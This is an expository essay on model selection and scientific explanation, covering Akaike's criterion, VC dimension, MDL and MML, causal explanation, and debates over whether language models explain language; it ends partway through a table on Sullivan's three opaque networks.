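Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, objected that this answer would also cast doubt on a theorist's success in proposing one specific curve for independent reasons and then finding that the data fall on it. Such a fit ought to be excellent evidence that the curve will predict well. They proposed that analysts trade fit against simplicity only among models they have reason to consider independently of the current data.

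Their argument depends on what the analyst would have done with different data. The theorist would have scored the same curve, so the score is a fair estimate on average. The cheat would have frozen a different curve, tuned to those data, so the cheat's procedure gives scores that are too high. In their simulations with cubics and 100 data points, the scores of frozen curves were too high by 4.0 on average, exactly the penalty that freezing had removed. They also tested a cubic fixed in advance, using only the samples where it happened to lie close to the best-fitting cubic. Its score was too high by only 0.43, while its average lead over the adjustable cubic model was 3.2.

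The five points illustrate both situations. If a theory had implied y = x before anyone took the readings, the relation would have no adjustable parameters and would score −1.50, rightly beating the fitted line. The frozen quartic's score should go back from 0 to −5.

The proposal also rules out long lists of arbitrary candidates, even if nobody tailors any of them to the data. Luck affects every score, and it probably contributes a lot to the best of a thousand. Fatollahi and Alishahi seem right on both counts, but their solution means that an analyst can no longer judge how far to trust a score from the equations and the data alone, because its reliability also depends on how someone came to consider the model.

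### Uniform convergence and VC dimension

Akaike's result concerns averages. Statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed from the late 1960s, gives guarantees that hold with high probability for a finite number of cases. These guarantees apply to any source, as long as the cases are independent and the source does not change. Sterkenburg and colleagues present the theory's main results for classification. The basic method, empirical risk minimisation, is to choose the function with the lowest training error from a model class H. The theory gives the conditions under which that function's true risk will also be close to the lowest in the class.

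The obstacle is the one Shalizi described: the function with the lowest training error may owe it partly to luck. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's solution was to control every function at once. A class has the uniform convergence property if, for any ε and δ above zero, there is a sample size at which the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the source:

|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H

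Whichever function the analyst then picks, its training error is within ε of its true risk.

Hoeffding's inequality shows that, for a class of M functions, ln(2M/δ)/(2ε²) cases are enough to have confidence 1 − δ that every training error is within ε of the true risk. This number grows slowly with M. For 95% confidence and a margin of five percentage points, it is 738 for one function, 2,120 for a thousand and 3,501 for a million.

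Most classes are infinite, so their capacity can't be measured by counting their members. It is measured by the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning the labels 0 and 1 to them, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Sterkenburg and his co-authors use the example of a shopper who sorts mangoes into good and bad by colour and softness. Each mango is a point on a plane, and the shopper draws a straight line between good and bad. For any three points that do not lie on one line, straight lines can produce all eight possible labellings. No set of four points allows all sixteen. The class of straight separating lines therefore has a VC dimension of 3.

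In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a class has the uniform convergence property if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and the smaller the dimension, the stronger the guarantee. The guarantee concerns the generalisation gap, which can be small even when the training error and the error on new data are both large. If the shopper's class contains only the rule "every mango is good", its VC dimension is zero and its training error is a very reliable guide to its error on new mangoes. The rule is useless if half the mangoes are rotten, but the shopper can learn that from the training error. The bounds also allow for the worst possible source, so they usually require far more data than a real problem needs, and designers of learning methods seldom use them directly. A method may still work when its class has a VC dimension that is infinite or too large for the available data, but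 this theorem then offers no useful assurance.

A small class may contain no good function, and a large one has a weak guarantee. Vapnik's structural risk minimisation handles this trade-off. The analyst orders classes H₁, H₂, … by capacity, calculates the margin εᵢ for each, and chooses the function with the smallest training error plus εᵢ. To cover all n classes together with confidence 1 − δ, the analyst must divide δ among them, which widens each margin slightly. Like Akaike's, this procedure penalises flexible models, but Akaike's penalty corrects an average error, while Vapnik's margin covers a worst case.

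### A family with one parameter and infinite capacity

Polynomials with more parameters have a larger capacity, but this is not true of all families of models. One rule, whose only parameter is α, assigns the label 1 when sin(αx) is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the desired labels are 0, 1 and 0. Setting α = 1011π produces them, because sin(101.1π) is negative, sin(10.11π) is positive and sin(1.011π) is negative. Setting α = 11π produces the labels 0, 1 and 1. The same construction works for any labels and any number of such inputs, so the family has an infinite VC dimension.

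The sine family is a problem for anyone who equates simplicity with few parameters. Akaike's penalty for it would be 1, although it can match any labels on arbitrarily large sets of inputs. This does not contradict Akaike's theorem, which assumes that the estimates are normally distributed around a true value. That assumption fails here, since changing one label moved α from 1011π to 11π. But the example shows that the number of parameters measures flexibility only in well-behaved families. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue further that the number of parameters is just one way of describing a class and has no special status as a measure of its complexity. Capacity is a property of the whole class, so a small class of very complicated functions can have the same guarantee as a small class of simple ones.

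### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to cast doubt on whether any method can reliably find models that predict new data. Suppose there are ten possible inputs, each with the label 0 or 1, and an analyst has seen the labels of six. The other four can have any of sixteen combinations of labels. If all sixteen count equally, any method of prediction will get two of the four right on average, since each guess is correct in exactly half of the combinations. This holds both for a method that the analyst chose by cross-validation and for one that predicts the opposite of whatever the data suggest. A method can do better than chance only if some combinations are more likely than others and its inductive bias suits the likely ones.

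Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald argued in 2021 against the conclusion that no learning method is more justified than another. They said it treats a learning method as something that turns data alone into predictions, so that its bias is a built-in assumption that needs defending. Many standard methods, such as empirical risk minimisation, also need a model class, which the user chooses for each problem. Given a class of finite VC dimension and enough data, empirical risk minimisation will probably find a function nearly as good as the best in the class, whatever the source of the data. If the labels are pure chance, this guarantee still holds but is useless, because the best function in the class is no better than a guess.

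Their reply refutes the claim that all methods are equally unjustified, because a method that does the opposite of what the data suggest has no such guarantee. The scientist is still responsible for choosing the class. The mango shopper, for example, needs some reason to think that colour and softness are related to taste.

### Simplicity and background facts

Norton believes that this kind of knowledge provides all the support that philosophers credit to simplicity. He points out that Akaike's derivation starts from assumptions about how the data arise and does not assume that nature is simple. The term k appears at the end as a correction for overfitting, and readers who already favour simple theories then interpret it as a reward for simplicity. One of his examples is a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. The hypothesis that its arrival times repeat in a cycle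 of three fits perfectly, but most people would say that it comes at about noon. On Norton's general account, their judgement is supported by the background fact that traffic delays buses at random. If three drivers with different habits took turns on the route, the cycle would be worth considering.

Like Norton, Sober held that the case for simplicity in Akaike's theorem depends on empirical assumptions, and he welcomed this as good news for empiricists. Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree with Norton on one point. They argue that the preference for classes of low capacity does not depend on any assumption that simpler models are more likely to be accurate, and that it remains valid where the truth is complicated. They are right about the generalisation gap. But a scientist also needs the class to contain a good predictor, and only facts about the problem can give reason to expect that it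 does.

Belot, in *Sober as a Judge*, raised a different difficulty for the claim that simplicity helps scientists to predict. Sober had argued that simplicity is relevant because Akaike's criterion is a good method and uses the number of parameters. But for a wide range of problems, leave-one-out cross-validation selects the same model as Akaike's criterion when the sample is large enough, and it does so without counting parameters. By the same reasoning, simplicity would be irrelevant. Belot's verdict was "not proven", because nobody had shown that all good methods resemble one rather than the other. The objection doesn't count against predictive accuracy as a standard, because both methods are meant to achieve it.

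## The view that the best description is the shortest one

Akaike's criterion measures simplicity by the number of adjustable parameters, and that number misleads for the sine family and the frozen quartic. Rissanen's proposal was to count bits instead. His minimum description length principle, or MDL, tells the analyst to choose the model h that minimises

L(h) + L(D | h)

The first term is the length of the model in bits, and the second is the length of the data D given the model. For a polynomial, the model is written as a list of coefficients to some chosen precision, and the data as a list of the readings' distances from the curve. A more flexible curve increases the first term and reduces the second. Freezing the quartic no longer helps, because the analyst still has to write out its five coefficients.

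*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) illustrates the idea with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order, and a code that exploits this proportion can describe it in about 7,200 bits. Any regularity in the data allows a shorter description, so the more an analyst can compress the data, the more the analyst has learned about them.

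### From probabilities to bits

A code gives each possible outcome its own string of binary digits. No string may be the beginning of another, or the reader could not tell where one ended. For three outcomes a, b and c, the strings 0, 10 and 11 satisfy this rule. Short strings are scarce: using 0 for a rules out every other string that starts with 0, which is half of them. In general, a string of length L uses up a share 2^−L of the available strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. Probabilities obey the same rule, so every probability distribution P has a matching code, with lengths

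L(x) = −log₂ P(x)

apart from rounding. The lengths 1, 2 and 2 in the example match probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼. If the data really come from P, no other code is shorter on average. L(D | h) is therefore the negative log-likelihood in base 2, and a model that fits better gives a shorter code for the data.

The scarcity of short strings also makes it hard to compress data by luck. Grünwald points out that any code has less than a one in a million chance of shortening a series of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits. But the analyst must fix the code before seeing the tosses, since a code made up afterwards could represent the observed series as the string 1. The same difference in timing separated the theorist who proposed a curve in advance from the cheat who froze one afterwards.

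### A hundred tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads 90 times in 100 tosses. A code for a fair coin uses one bit for each toss, or 100 bits in all. A code for a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads uses 0.15 bits for each head and 3.32 for each tail, which comes to 46.9 bits.

The sender must also state the bias. There are 101 possible numbers of heads in 100 tosses, so giving the exact number would take 6.7 bits. That is more precision than the data justify, because the observed share of heads usually differs from the true chance by a few hundredths. Choosing from a coarser list of values, with gaps proportional to 1/√n for n tosses, takes about ½ log₂ n bits plus a small constant. For 100 tosses, this is 3.3 bits, ignoring the constant.

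| Heads in 100 tosses | Fair-coin code | Biased-coin code, tosses only | Biased-coin code with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 100 | 99.3 | 102.6 |
| 60 | 100 | 97.1 | 100.4 |
| 61 | 100 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| 90 | 100 | 46.9 | 50.2 |

With 90 heads, stating the bias makes the description much shorter. With 55, stating it takes 3.3 bits and saves only 0.7, so the fair coin gives the shorter description. Akaike's criterion requires less evidence of a bias. Its penalty is equivalent to 1.4 bits regardless of the number of tosses, and it selects the biased coin from 58 heads upwards.

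### Coding as prediction

The sender can also transmit the tosses without stating the bias. Before each toss, sender and receiver both calculate the chance of heads by Laplace's rule, which is (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2), and use the matching code. After nine heads in ten tosses, the rule gives heads a chance of 10/12, so another head takes 0.26 bits and a tail takes 2.58. The total is 50.6 bits for any series of 100 tosses with 90 heads and 102.3 bits for any with 55.

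The code length for each toss is also a score for the forecast of that toss, low if the forecaster gave a high probability to what happened. The length of the whole code is the sum of these scores, and the forecaster makes each forecast before seeing the toss. Grünwald compares this with cross-validation, except that here the forecaster predicts each case exactly once and only from earlier cases. The total includes the poor forecasts at the start, when there was little to learn from, so a method that learns slowly but ends with a lower true risk can have the longer code.

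Coding one case at a time also makes it possible to apply MDL to neural networks. The sender and receiver train identical networks as the labels arrive, so the parameters never have to be sent, and the code can be much shorter than the plain list of labels. Sending the parameters would take far more bits than it could save, because a million parameters at 16 bits each take 16 million bits, whereas the labels of 60,000 images in ten classes take only about 199,000 bits with no model at all.

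### Complexity without counting parameters

The two-part code leaves the analyst to decide how to write down the model. Rissanen later removed much of this freedom by giving each model class a single code for the data. He chose the code that, in the worst case, exceeds the code of the best-fitting member by the fewest bits. That excess is the complexity of the class:

C = log₂ Σ P(x | θ̂(x))

The sum runs over every data set x that could have occurred, and θ̂(x) is the parameter value that fits x best. C is large if the class could have fitted many different data sets well, so it gives a numerical answer to Roberts and Pashler's question about what a theory could not fit. A class that contains only the fair coin has a C of zero. For 100 tosses of a coin with unknown bias, C is 3.7 bits, close to the rougher figure of 3.3. The sine rule can produce any labels for n suitable inputs, so each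 of the 2ⁿ labellings adds 1 to the sum and C is n bits. Listing the labels without a model also takes n bits, so the sine rule does not compress them.

Classes with the same number of parameters can also differ in complexity. Stevens's law, y = ax^b, and Fechner's law, y = a ln(x + b), both relate a physical quantity such as the intensity of light to how strong it seems to an observer. Grünwald reports an experiment in which Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt drew samples of four noisy points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to them. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of the samples. Akaike's criterion gives the two laws the same penalty, so it would have picked the wrong law in those samples. MDL gives Stevens's law the higher complexity.

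Rissanen did not want his method to depend on the existence of a true model. He regarded models as languages for describing useful properties of data, and noise as the bits left over once the model is given. This gives "best" a meaning even when every candidate is false, but it does not guarantee that the best model will then give good results. Grünwald and John Langford found classification problems with no true candidate in which MDL keeps choosing an overly complex model no matter how much data there is. Grünwald admits this is ironic, since MDL was supposed to work without a true model.

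### Minimum message length and the case against Akaike

Chris Wallace and David Boulton published a similar principle, minimum message length (MML), in 1968, ten years before Rissanen. In MML, the message always has two parts, and the statistician designs the code to be shortest on average, given prior probabilities for the models and their parameters. Choosing a code for models amounts to giving each model h a prior probability of 2^−L(h), so the model that gives the shortest message is the one with the highest product of prior probability and likelihood.

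In *Bayes not Bust!*, Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2006) apply MML to 100 trials with an unknown chance of success, treating all chances as equally probable beforehand. The best code contains only ten possible estimates. Any number of successes from 33 to 49 leads to the same estimate, 0.41, because stating the estimate more precisely would add more bits than it would save in encoding the data.

Dowe and colleagues criticised Forster and Sober, who had used Akaike's criterion to argue that philosophers of science can do without Bayesian priors. They report that minimum message length (MML) did better than the criterion in every test they tried. Their most interesting objection concerns problems in which the number of parameters grows with the data, such as the Neyman–Scott problem. Suppose a laboratory weighs each of many objects twice to estimate the variance σ² of the scale's errors. Each new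 object adds another unknown weight but only two readings. As the number of objects grows, the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance approaches σ²/2 instead of the true value, σ².

Aiming for predictive accuracy does not recover the scale's true variance, σ², either. The natural forecast for a third weighing is the mean of the first two. That mean has an error variance of σ²/2, which adds to the scale's own σ², so the best variance to state for the forecast is 1.5σ². Dowe and colleagues conclude that inference and prediction are different goals, and the example supports them. It is a weaker objection to predictive accuracy as one goal among several, because 1.5σ² is the right variance for forecasting the third weighing.

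### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used compression to say when a pattern is really present in data. He printed six frames of 900 dots each, all made from the same five black bars but with different amounts of noise. Sending a frame dot by dot, as a bit map, takes 900 bits. When few dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. With 1% of the dots wrong, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about 73 bits, and with 25% wrong it takes about 730. With half of them wrong it takes the full 900, and the bars are no longer visible. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

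Many descriptions of the same data can pass this test, whereas MDL looks for the shortest. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to do more calculation. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to call either of them wrong. Given enough dots, MDL would favour Brown's pattern, because the extra bits needed to state it are counted only once, while its greater accuracy keeps reducing the bits needed to encode the dots. But MDL ignores the work of calculating, which is Jones's reason for keeping the simpler pattern.

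### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

The most general way to describe data is with a computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a data set is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at this idea in the 1960s. Solomonoff also used it for prediction. He gave each program a prior weight of 2^−length, then predicted what comes next by taking a weighted average of the predictions of all programs whose output agrees with the data so far.

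By this standard even Dennett's noisiest frame may contain a pattern, because he made the noise with a pseudo-random number generator, which is a short program. For 900 dots the program might be longer than the bit map, but for millions of dots it would be far shorter. No program can find the shortest program for every data set, so practical MDL uses more limited languages, such as lists of polynomial coefficients, and misses any regularity that they can't express.

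The length of a program also depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, however, there is a constant c such that the lengths of the shortest programs for any data set differ by at most c bits. This is because a program in one language will run in the other with an interpreter, and c is roughly the interpreter's length. The constant becomes negligible as the data grow without limit, but with finite data the choice of language can determine what counts as simple. For example, someone could design a language with a one-letter command for printing one particular random-looking series of 10,000 binary digits. The series would be extremely simple in that language, and the bound would still hold, with a c of about 10,000.

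How much the language matters depends on how decisive the data are. Suppose a language's phrase for "a 0.55 chance of heads" were as short as its phrase for "a fair coin". Then 55 heads would favour the biased coin by 0.7 bits. To reverse the verdict on 90 heads, a language's phrase for the 0.9 chance would have to be at least 53 bits longer than its phrase for the fair coin. That is equivalent to prior odds of about 10¹⁶ to 1 against the bias.

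Grünwald answers the charge of arbitrariness by saying that analysts are not free to use any code they like. For a finite list of well-behaved classes, Rissanen's later method prescribes the code, and the result is the same however the analyst expresses the parameters. Grünwald concedes that some arbitrariness returns when the list or C is infinite. Dowe and colleagues accept the dependence on language, because a language that sender and receiver both consider efficient expresses their prior beliefs. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse adds a test. According to the Santa Fe Institute, he argues that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex the interpretation it requires, which would count against the language with the one-letter command. Under all these replies, the analyst must still judge, before seeing the data, which models or languages deserve consideration, and Norton would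 say that background facts have to support that judgement.

Grünwald answers the objection that the world is often complicated much as Sterkenburg and colleagues do, by arguing that preferring simple models is a strategy for learning from limited data. If the true curve is y = e^x, which no polynomial equals, MDL selects polynomials of increasingly high degree as data accumulate, and over a finite interval they converge on the curve. Defenders of MML cannot give Grünwald's answer so easily, because they interpret the same code lengths as prior probabilities.

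### Short descriptions and causes

*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarises the principle as the claim that the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation of them. This is too strong if explaining means giving causes. The 50-bit description of the coin gives the chance of heads as 0.9, and would be the same whether the coin was bent or the person tossing it was cheating.

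Some philosophers go further and identify the laws of nature with the algorithms in the best compression of all empirical data. Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, objects that the universe seems incompressible, based partly on the practice of science. MDL does not depend on who is right, because a single data set can be compressible even if the whole universe is not.

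McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that compression cannot even distinguish patterns that have a cause from those that don't. Suppose a structure in the world causes pattern P in some data, while nothing causes pattern Q. Other causes produce the rest of the data, which the analyst treats as noise. An experimenter could change those other causes until Q accounted for more of the variation than P. The shortest description would then use Q, even though only P has a cause.

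This assumption is hard to maintain. If an experimenter arranged the disturbances to produce Q, then Q would have a cause. If the disturbances were unrelated to Q, a code based on Q and fixed in advance would be unlikely to save many bits by luck. McAllister himself believes that every component of a data set has some cause, and concludes that all patterns are equally real.

His examples better support a more modest objection, that a short description can fail to separate several causes. Measurements of sea level include a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator caused by the earth's rotation, hills and valleys of up to 150 metres or so caused by uneven gravity, and smaller variations caused by tides, winds and currents. A single formula might compress all these heights well without separating the effect of rotation from that of gravity. This would not have troubled Dennett, who thought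 that a real pattern could arise from many small processes, with no single orderly mechanism behind it. But an oceanographer who wants to know why the sea is higher near Iceland than near Sri Lanka needs to separate the causes.

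## The view that a good model explains the phenomenon

On the explanatory view, a good model explains why the phenomenon is as it is. An oceanographer may have an accurate map of sea heights and still not know why the sea is higher near Iceland than near Sri Lanka. A closer fit, a better forecast or a shorter formula would improve the map without answering that question. Most philosophers who write about explanation agree that a description can be true, accurate and well supported without being an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a guidebook to birds, which may describe a species perfectly without explaining how it develops or why it behaves as it does.

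### The flagpole and its shadow

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises that include a law of nature. For example, Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities together imply where Mars will be at a later date. On this account, an explanation shows that the event was to be expected, so explaining an event is very close to predicting it from laws.

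The account leaves out the direction of explanation, as the example of a flagpole shows. Light travels in straight lines, so when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h/tan θ. With the sun at 40°, a 10-metre pole has a shadow of 11.9 metres, and the deduction explains why the shadow is that long. But the same law gives h = s tan θ, so anyone who measures the shadow can deduce that the pole is 10 metres high. Nobody thinks that the shadow explains the pole's height. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that the difference is causal, because the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. The two formulas fit and predict equally well and are about equally short, so we cannot use those standards to decide which one explains.

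Salmon also pointed out that a deduction can cite something irrelevant. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant. This generalisation has no exceptions and correctly predicts that a man who takes the pills will not become pregnant, but taking them makes no difference to the outcome.

### What would happen if something changed

In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) proposed that an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. His example is the electric field around a long straight wire with charge λ per unit length. Physicists derive from Coulomb's law that the field at distance r is E = λ/(2πε₀r), where ε₀ is a constant. The derivation shows that doubling the charge would double the field and that replacing copper with iron would not change it. The same method also gives the field of a wire bent into a circle.

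Of the two, only the flagpole passes this test. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow to 9.5 metres, but shining a lamp on the end of the shadow shortens it without changing the pole.

These changes have to be of a particular kind, which Woodward calls interventions. To test whether X explains Y, an intervention on X should meet three conditions:

- It is the only reason that X changes.
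- It affects Y, if at all, only through X.
- It is not correlated with any other cause of Y.

The definition uses the word "cause", so it does not reduce causation to anything simpler. It is still usable, because an experimenter can know how X came to change without yet knowing whether X affects Y. A natural process can also count as an intervention.

Woodward uses a barometer as an example of a good predictor that explains nothing. Suppose that the barometer reads low on exactly the days when air pressure falls, and that a storm always follows. The rule "expect a storm when the barometer reads low" then makes no errors, however many new days a forecaster tests it on. But if someone started setting the dial every morning by tossing a coin, the rule would fail, because the storms depend on the air pressure and not on the dial.

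| | Nobody touches the dial | A coin toss sets the dial |
|---|---|---|
| Storms on days with a low reading | 100% | 30% |
| Storms on days with a high reading | 0% | 30% |
| Days on which the barometer rule is right | 100% | 50% |
| Days on which a rule using air pressure is right | 100% | 100% |

The coin toss is an intervention because it has nothing to do with the weather. A keeper who turned the dial down whenever dark clouds gathered would not be intervening in Woodward's sense, and the dial would still appear to cause storms. As long as nobody interferes with the barometer, it is all a sailor needs to decide whether to leave harbour, but its perfect record doesn't help anyone prevent a storm.

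Some explanatory generalisations hold under a wider range of changes than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) compares Hooke's law, which relates a spring's pull to its extension but fails when the spring is overstretched, with Newton's law of gravitation, which holds for a much wider range of masses and distances. Some philosophers think an explanation should also describe the mechanism. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how. Carl Craver considers even the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse only a sketch, because it includes the opening and closing of membrane channels but not the molecular machinery that moves them. His critics reply that leaving out detail can make an explanation better.

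### Six planets and one acceleration

Newton arrived at a law for the sun's attraction at every distance, although nobody could move a planet to measure the attraction elsewhere. Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, argue that he did so by requiring more of his evidence than predictive accuracy.

Johannes Kepler found that a planet's period T is proportional to R^(3/2), where R is its average distance from the sun. A quartic polynomial in R fitted to the six planets that Newton knew comes closer to their recorded periods than Kepler's law does. If the only new data were more measurements of the same six planets, the quartic would predict them better. Akaike's criterion estimates accuracy on repetitions of the same experiment, so it gives no reason to reject the quartic.

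Newton instead used the periods to measure each planet's acceleration towards the sun, which is 4π²R/T². If acceleration falls with the square of the distance, each planet also provides an estimate of the acceleration at any other distance d, namely (4π²R/T²)(R/d)². Myrvold and Harper calculated this estimate for 7 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the earth to the sun), where none of the six planets orbits. The last column shows the estimates the same orbits would give if acceleration fell in proportion to the distance. The units are AU per year squared.

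| Planet | Estimate at 7 AU, acceleration falling as 1/d² | Estimate at 7 AU, acceleration falling as 1/d |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.8060 | 14.57 |
| Venus | 0.8055 | 7.80 |
| Earth | 0.8057 | 5.64 |
| Mars | 0.8060 | 3.70 |
| Jupiter | 0.8069 | 1.09 |
| Saturn | 0.8120 | 0.59 |

Under the inverse-square law the six estimates agree to within 1%, though they could easily have disagreed. The law is also supported by a different phenomenon, which is that the long axis of each planet's orbit keeps pointing in almost the same direction. Newton proved that if the axis turns by p degrees per revolution, the force varies with distance R as R^γ, with γ = (360/(360 + p))² − 3. If the axis does not turn, the exponent is exactly −2, and a turn of one degree per revolution would make it −2.0055. The steadiness of a single orbit's axis and the pattern across all six orbits therefore give agreeing measurements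 of the same causal quantity, whereas the coefficients of the quartic measure nothing beyond the curve itself.

The philosopher Howard Stein asked Harper how this evidence could exclude a force that obeys the inverse-square law near the six orbits but varies wildly between them. Myrvold and Harper answer that adopting such a hypothesis means losing the agreeing measurements without gaining comparable ones. Halley's comet, which travels between about 0.6 and 35 AU from the Sun, returned in 1759 as Alexis Clairaut had predicted, but Myrvold and Harper think astronomers were entitled to dismiss the wild alternatives even before then.

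Their argument works against judging a model by its accuracy on repeated measurements of the same planets. It is weaker against judging it by predictive accuracy in general, because the quartic predicts a new planet's period badly. A quartic through the other five planets gives Jupiter a period of 10.5 years, while Kepler's law gives 11.87 and the true figure is 11.86. Testing on omitted planets would have favoured Kepler's law too. The agreeing measurements add a reason to expect the law to hold at distances where there is no planet to test it on.

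### Chomsky's three levels and Norvig's reply

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished three levels of success for a theory of language. A grammar is observationally adequate if it gets the recorded facts right. It is descriptively adequate if it also captures what speakers tacitly know. A theory of language has explanatory adequacy if it shows why children arrive at that grammar from the speech they hear. This sense of explanation is narrower than the general one.

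A complete list of English words, for example, correctly includes "brick" and omits "blick" and "bnick". But English speakers can tell that "blick" could be a word and "bnick" could not, so a descriptively adequate grammar needs a rule about which sounds may begin a word. Explanatory adequacy requires an account of how children come to follow that rule without being taught it.

At a symposium at MIT in 2011, Chomsky complained that statistical work on language treats approximating "unanalyzed data" as success, a notion he thought was new in the history of science. The computer scientist Peter Norvig replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that science has always combined gathering facts with making theories. He also pointed out that Newton's law of gravitation is a trained model, since physicists estimate its constant from noisy experiments.

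Norvig thought Chomsky had dismissed all probabilistic models because of the faults of one old kind, which predicts each word from the few words before it. In 1957 Chomsky had observed that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse are not, although English speakers had encountered neither. Even a crude model of the old kind, which Norvig trained on books published from 1800 to 1954, assigned the grammatical version a probability about 10,000 times higher than the reversed one.

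Norvig accepted that a model can be accurate without giving insight. In a corpus of a trillion words, the spelling rule "I before E" is right 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because words like "science" and "ancient" outnumber words like "receive" by almost three to one. A table of probabilities for four-letter sequences could be far more accurate, but he said it would give no concise insight into spelling, because such insight requires knowledge of sounds, syllables and the languages that words come from. He added that a model with that knowledge could also be probabilistic and trained.

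Another of Norvig's examples supports him less well. When n justices of the US Supreme Court all shake hands, there are n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. A table for n from 0 to 9 gives the same numbers, and Norvig says that the formula and the table express the same theory. They differ by Woodward's test, because only the formula shows that adding a tenth justice would raise the number to 45.

Norvig also looked through issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes, and judged that all the work was more about accurate modelling than insight, though he admitted he might be biased. Even if he is right, scientists can value accurate facts without thinking that accuracy answers every question. For example, an accurate model of English text does not by itself explain how a child learns English.

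### Can language models explain language?

Language models have improved greatly since 2011 and can now hold long, coherent conversations, but linguists still disagree about what they explain. An article by Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald in favour of using language models in linguistics drew 25 commentaries. In one, *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Johan Bolhuis and colleagues called the models useless for linguistics. They argued that the models extract probabilities from vast numbers of word strings, whereas human language is a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought. Gary Lupyan took the opposite side in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), calling it unscientific to judge the models by their agreement with one particular theory of language. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) likewise objects that critics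 such as Chomsky rely on contestable theories.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that a model trained on strings can learn more than facts about strings, just as children learn more than facts about sound. They cite two experiments on turning statements into questions. To make a question from "the dog that is barking is hungry", speakers follow a hierarchical rule and move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. A rule based only on word order might move the first one. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a different training objective, and their models learned the hierarchical rule. This result bears on Chomsky's third level because it concerns what makes a learner prefer one rule to another when the data permit both.

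Futrell and Mahowald do not think language models replace linguistic theories, and they concede that the models have not matched those theories in explaining human language. *A conclusive remark on linguistic theorizing and language modeling* (2025) is harsher, granting the models at most observational adequacy. It would judge higher levels of adequacy by how simple a theory is and how efficiently its constraints guide learning. Other commentators, including Philip Resnik, warned that a model can match human behaviour but produce it by quite different steps.

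*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) separates two kinds of explanation that this debate often conflates. A how-possibly explanation shows one way something could happen, and a how-actually explanation shows how it does happen. A language model can provide a how-possibly explanation even if it works nothing like a brain, so it can test the claim that language can't be learned without innate, language-specific machinery. To explain how people actually learn language, the model would have to take in the same type of input as people and broadly predict their behaviour, and its internal structure would have to correspond to human neural mechanisms at some suitable level of abstraction. The amount of input matters even for a how-possibly explanation, because a model trained on far more words than any child hears shows only that language can be learned from that much input.

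### Sullivan on opaque models

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence that the dependencies in the model also hold in the world. Critics often object that nobody understands how a large network works, but Sullivan argues that this opacity matters less.

Her first example is a simple model unrelated to machine learning. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, although a coin could stay where it was with only 30% of its neighbours like itself. The model was completely transparent, but at first it showed only how segregation could arise. Studies of real neighbourhoods in the early 1990s supplied limited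 evidence that a preference for similar neighbours is an actual cause, and examining each coin's movements would have added nothing to that evidence.

Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

| Network | Task | Evidence linking the model to the phenomenon |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Patient | Predict 78 medical conditions from hospital records | Partial: researchers often do not know why particular patients develop these diseases |
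| Melanoma classifier | Recognise skin cancer in photographs | Strong: doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer |
| Sexual orientation classifier | Tell gay from straight people in dating-site photographs | Very weak |

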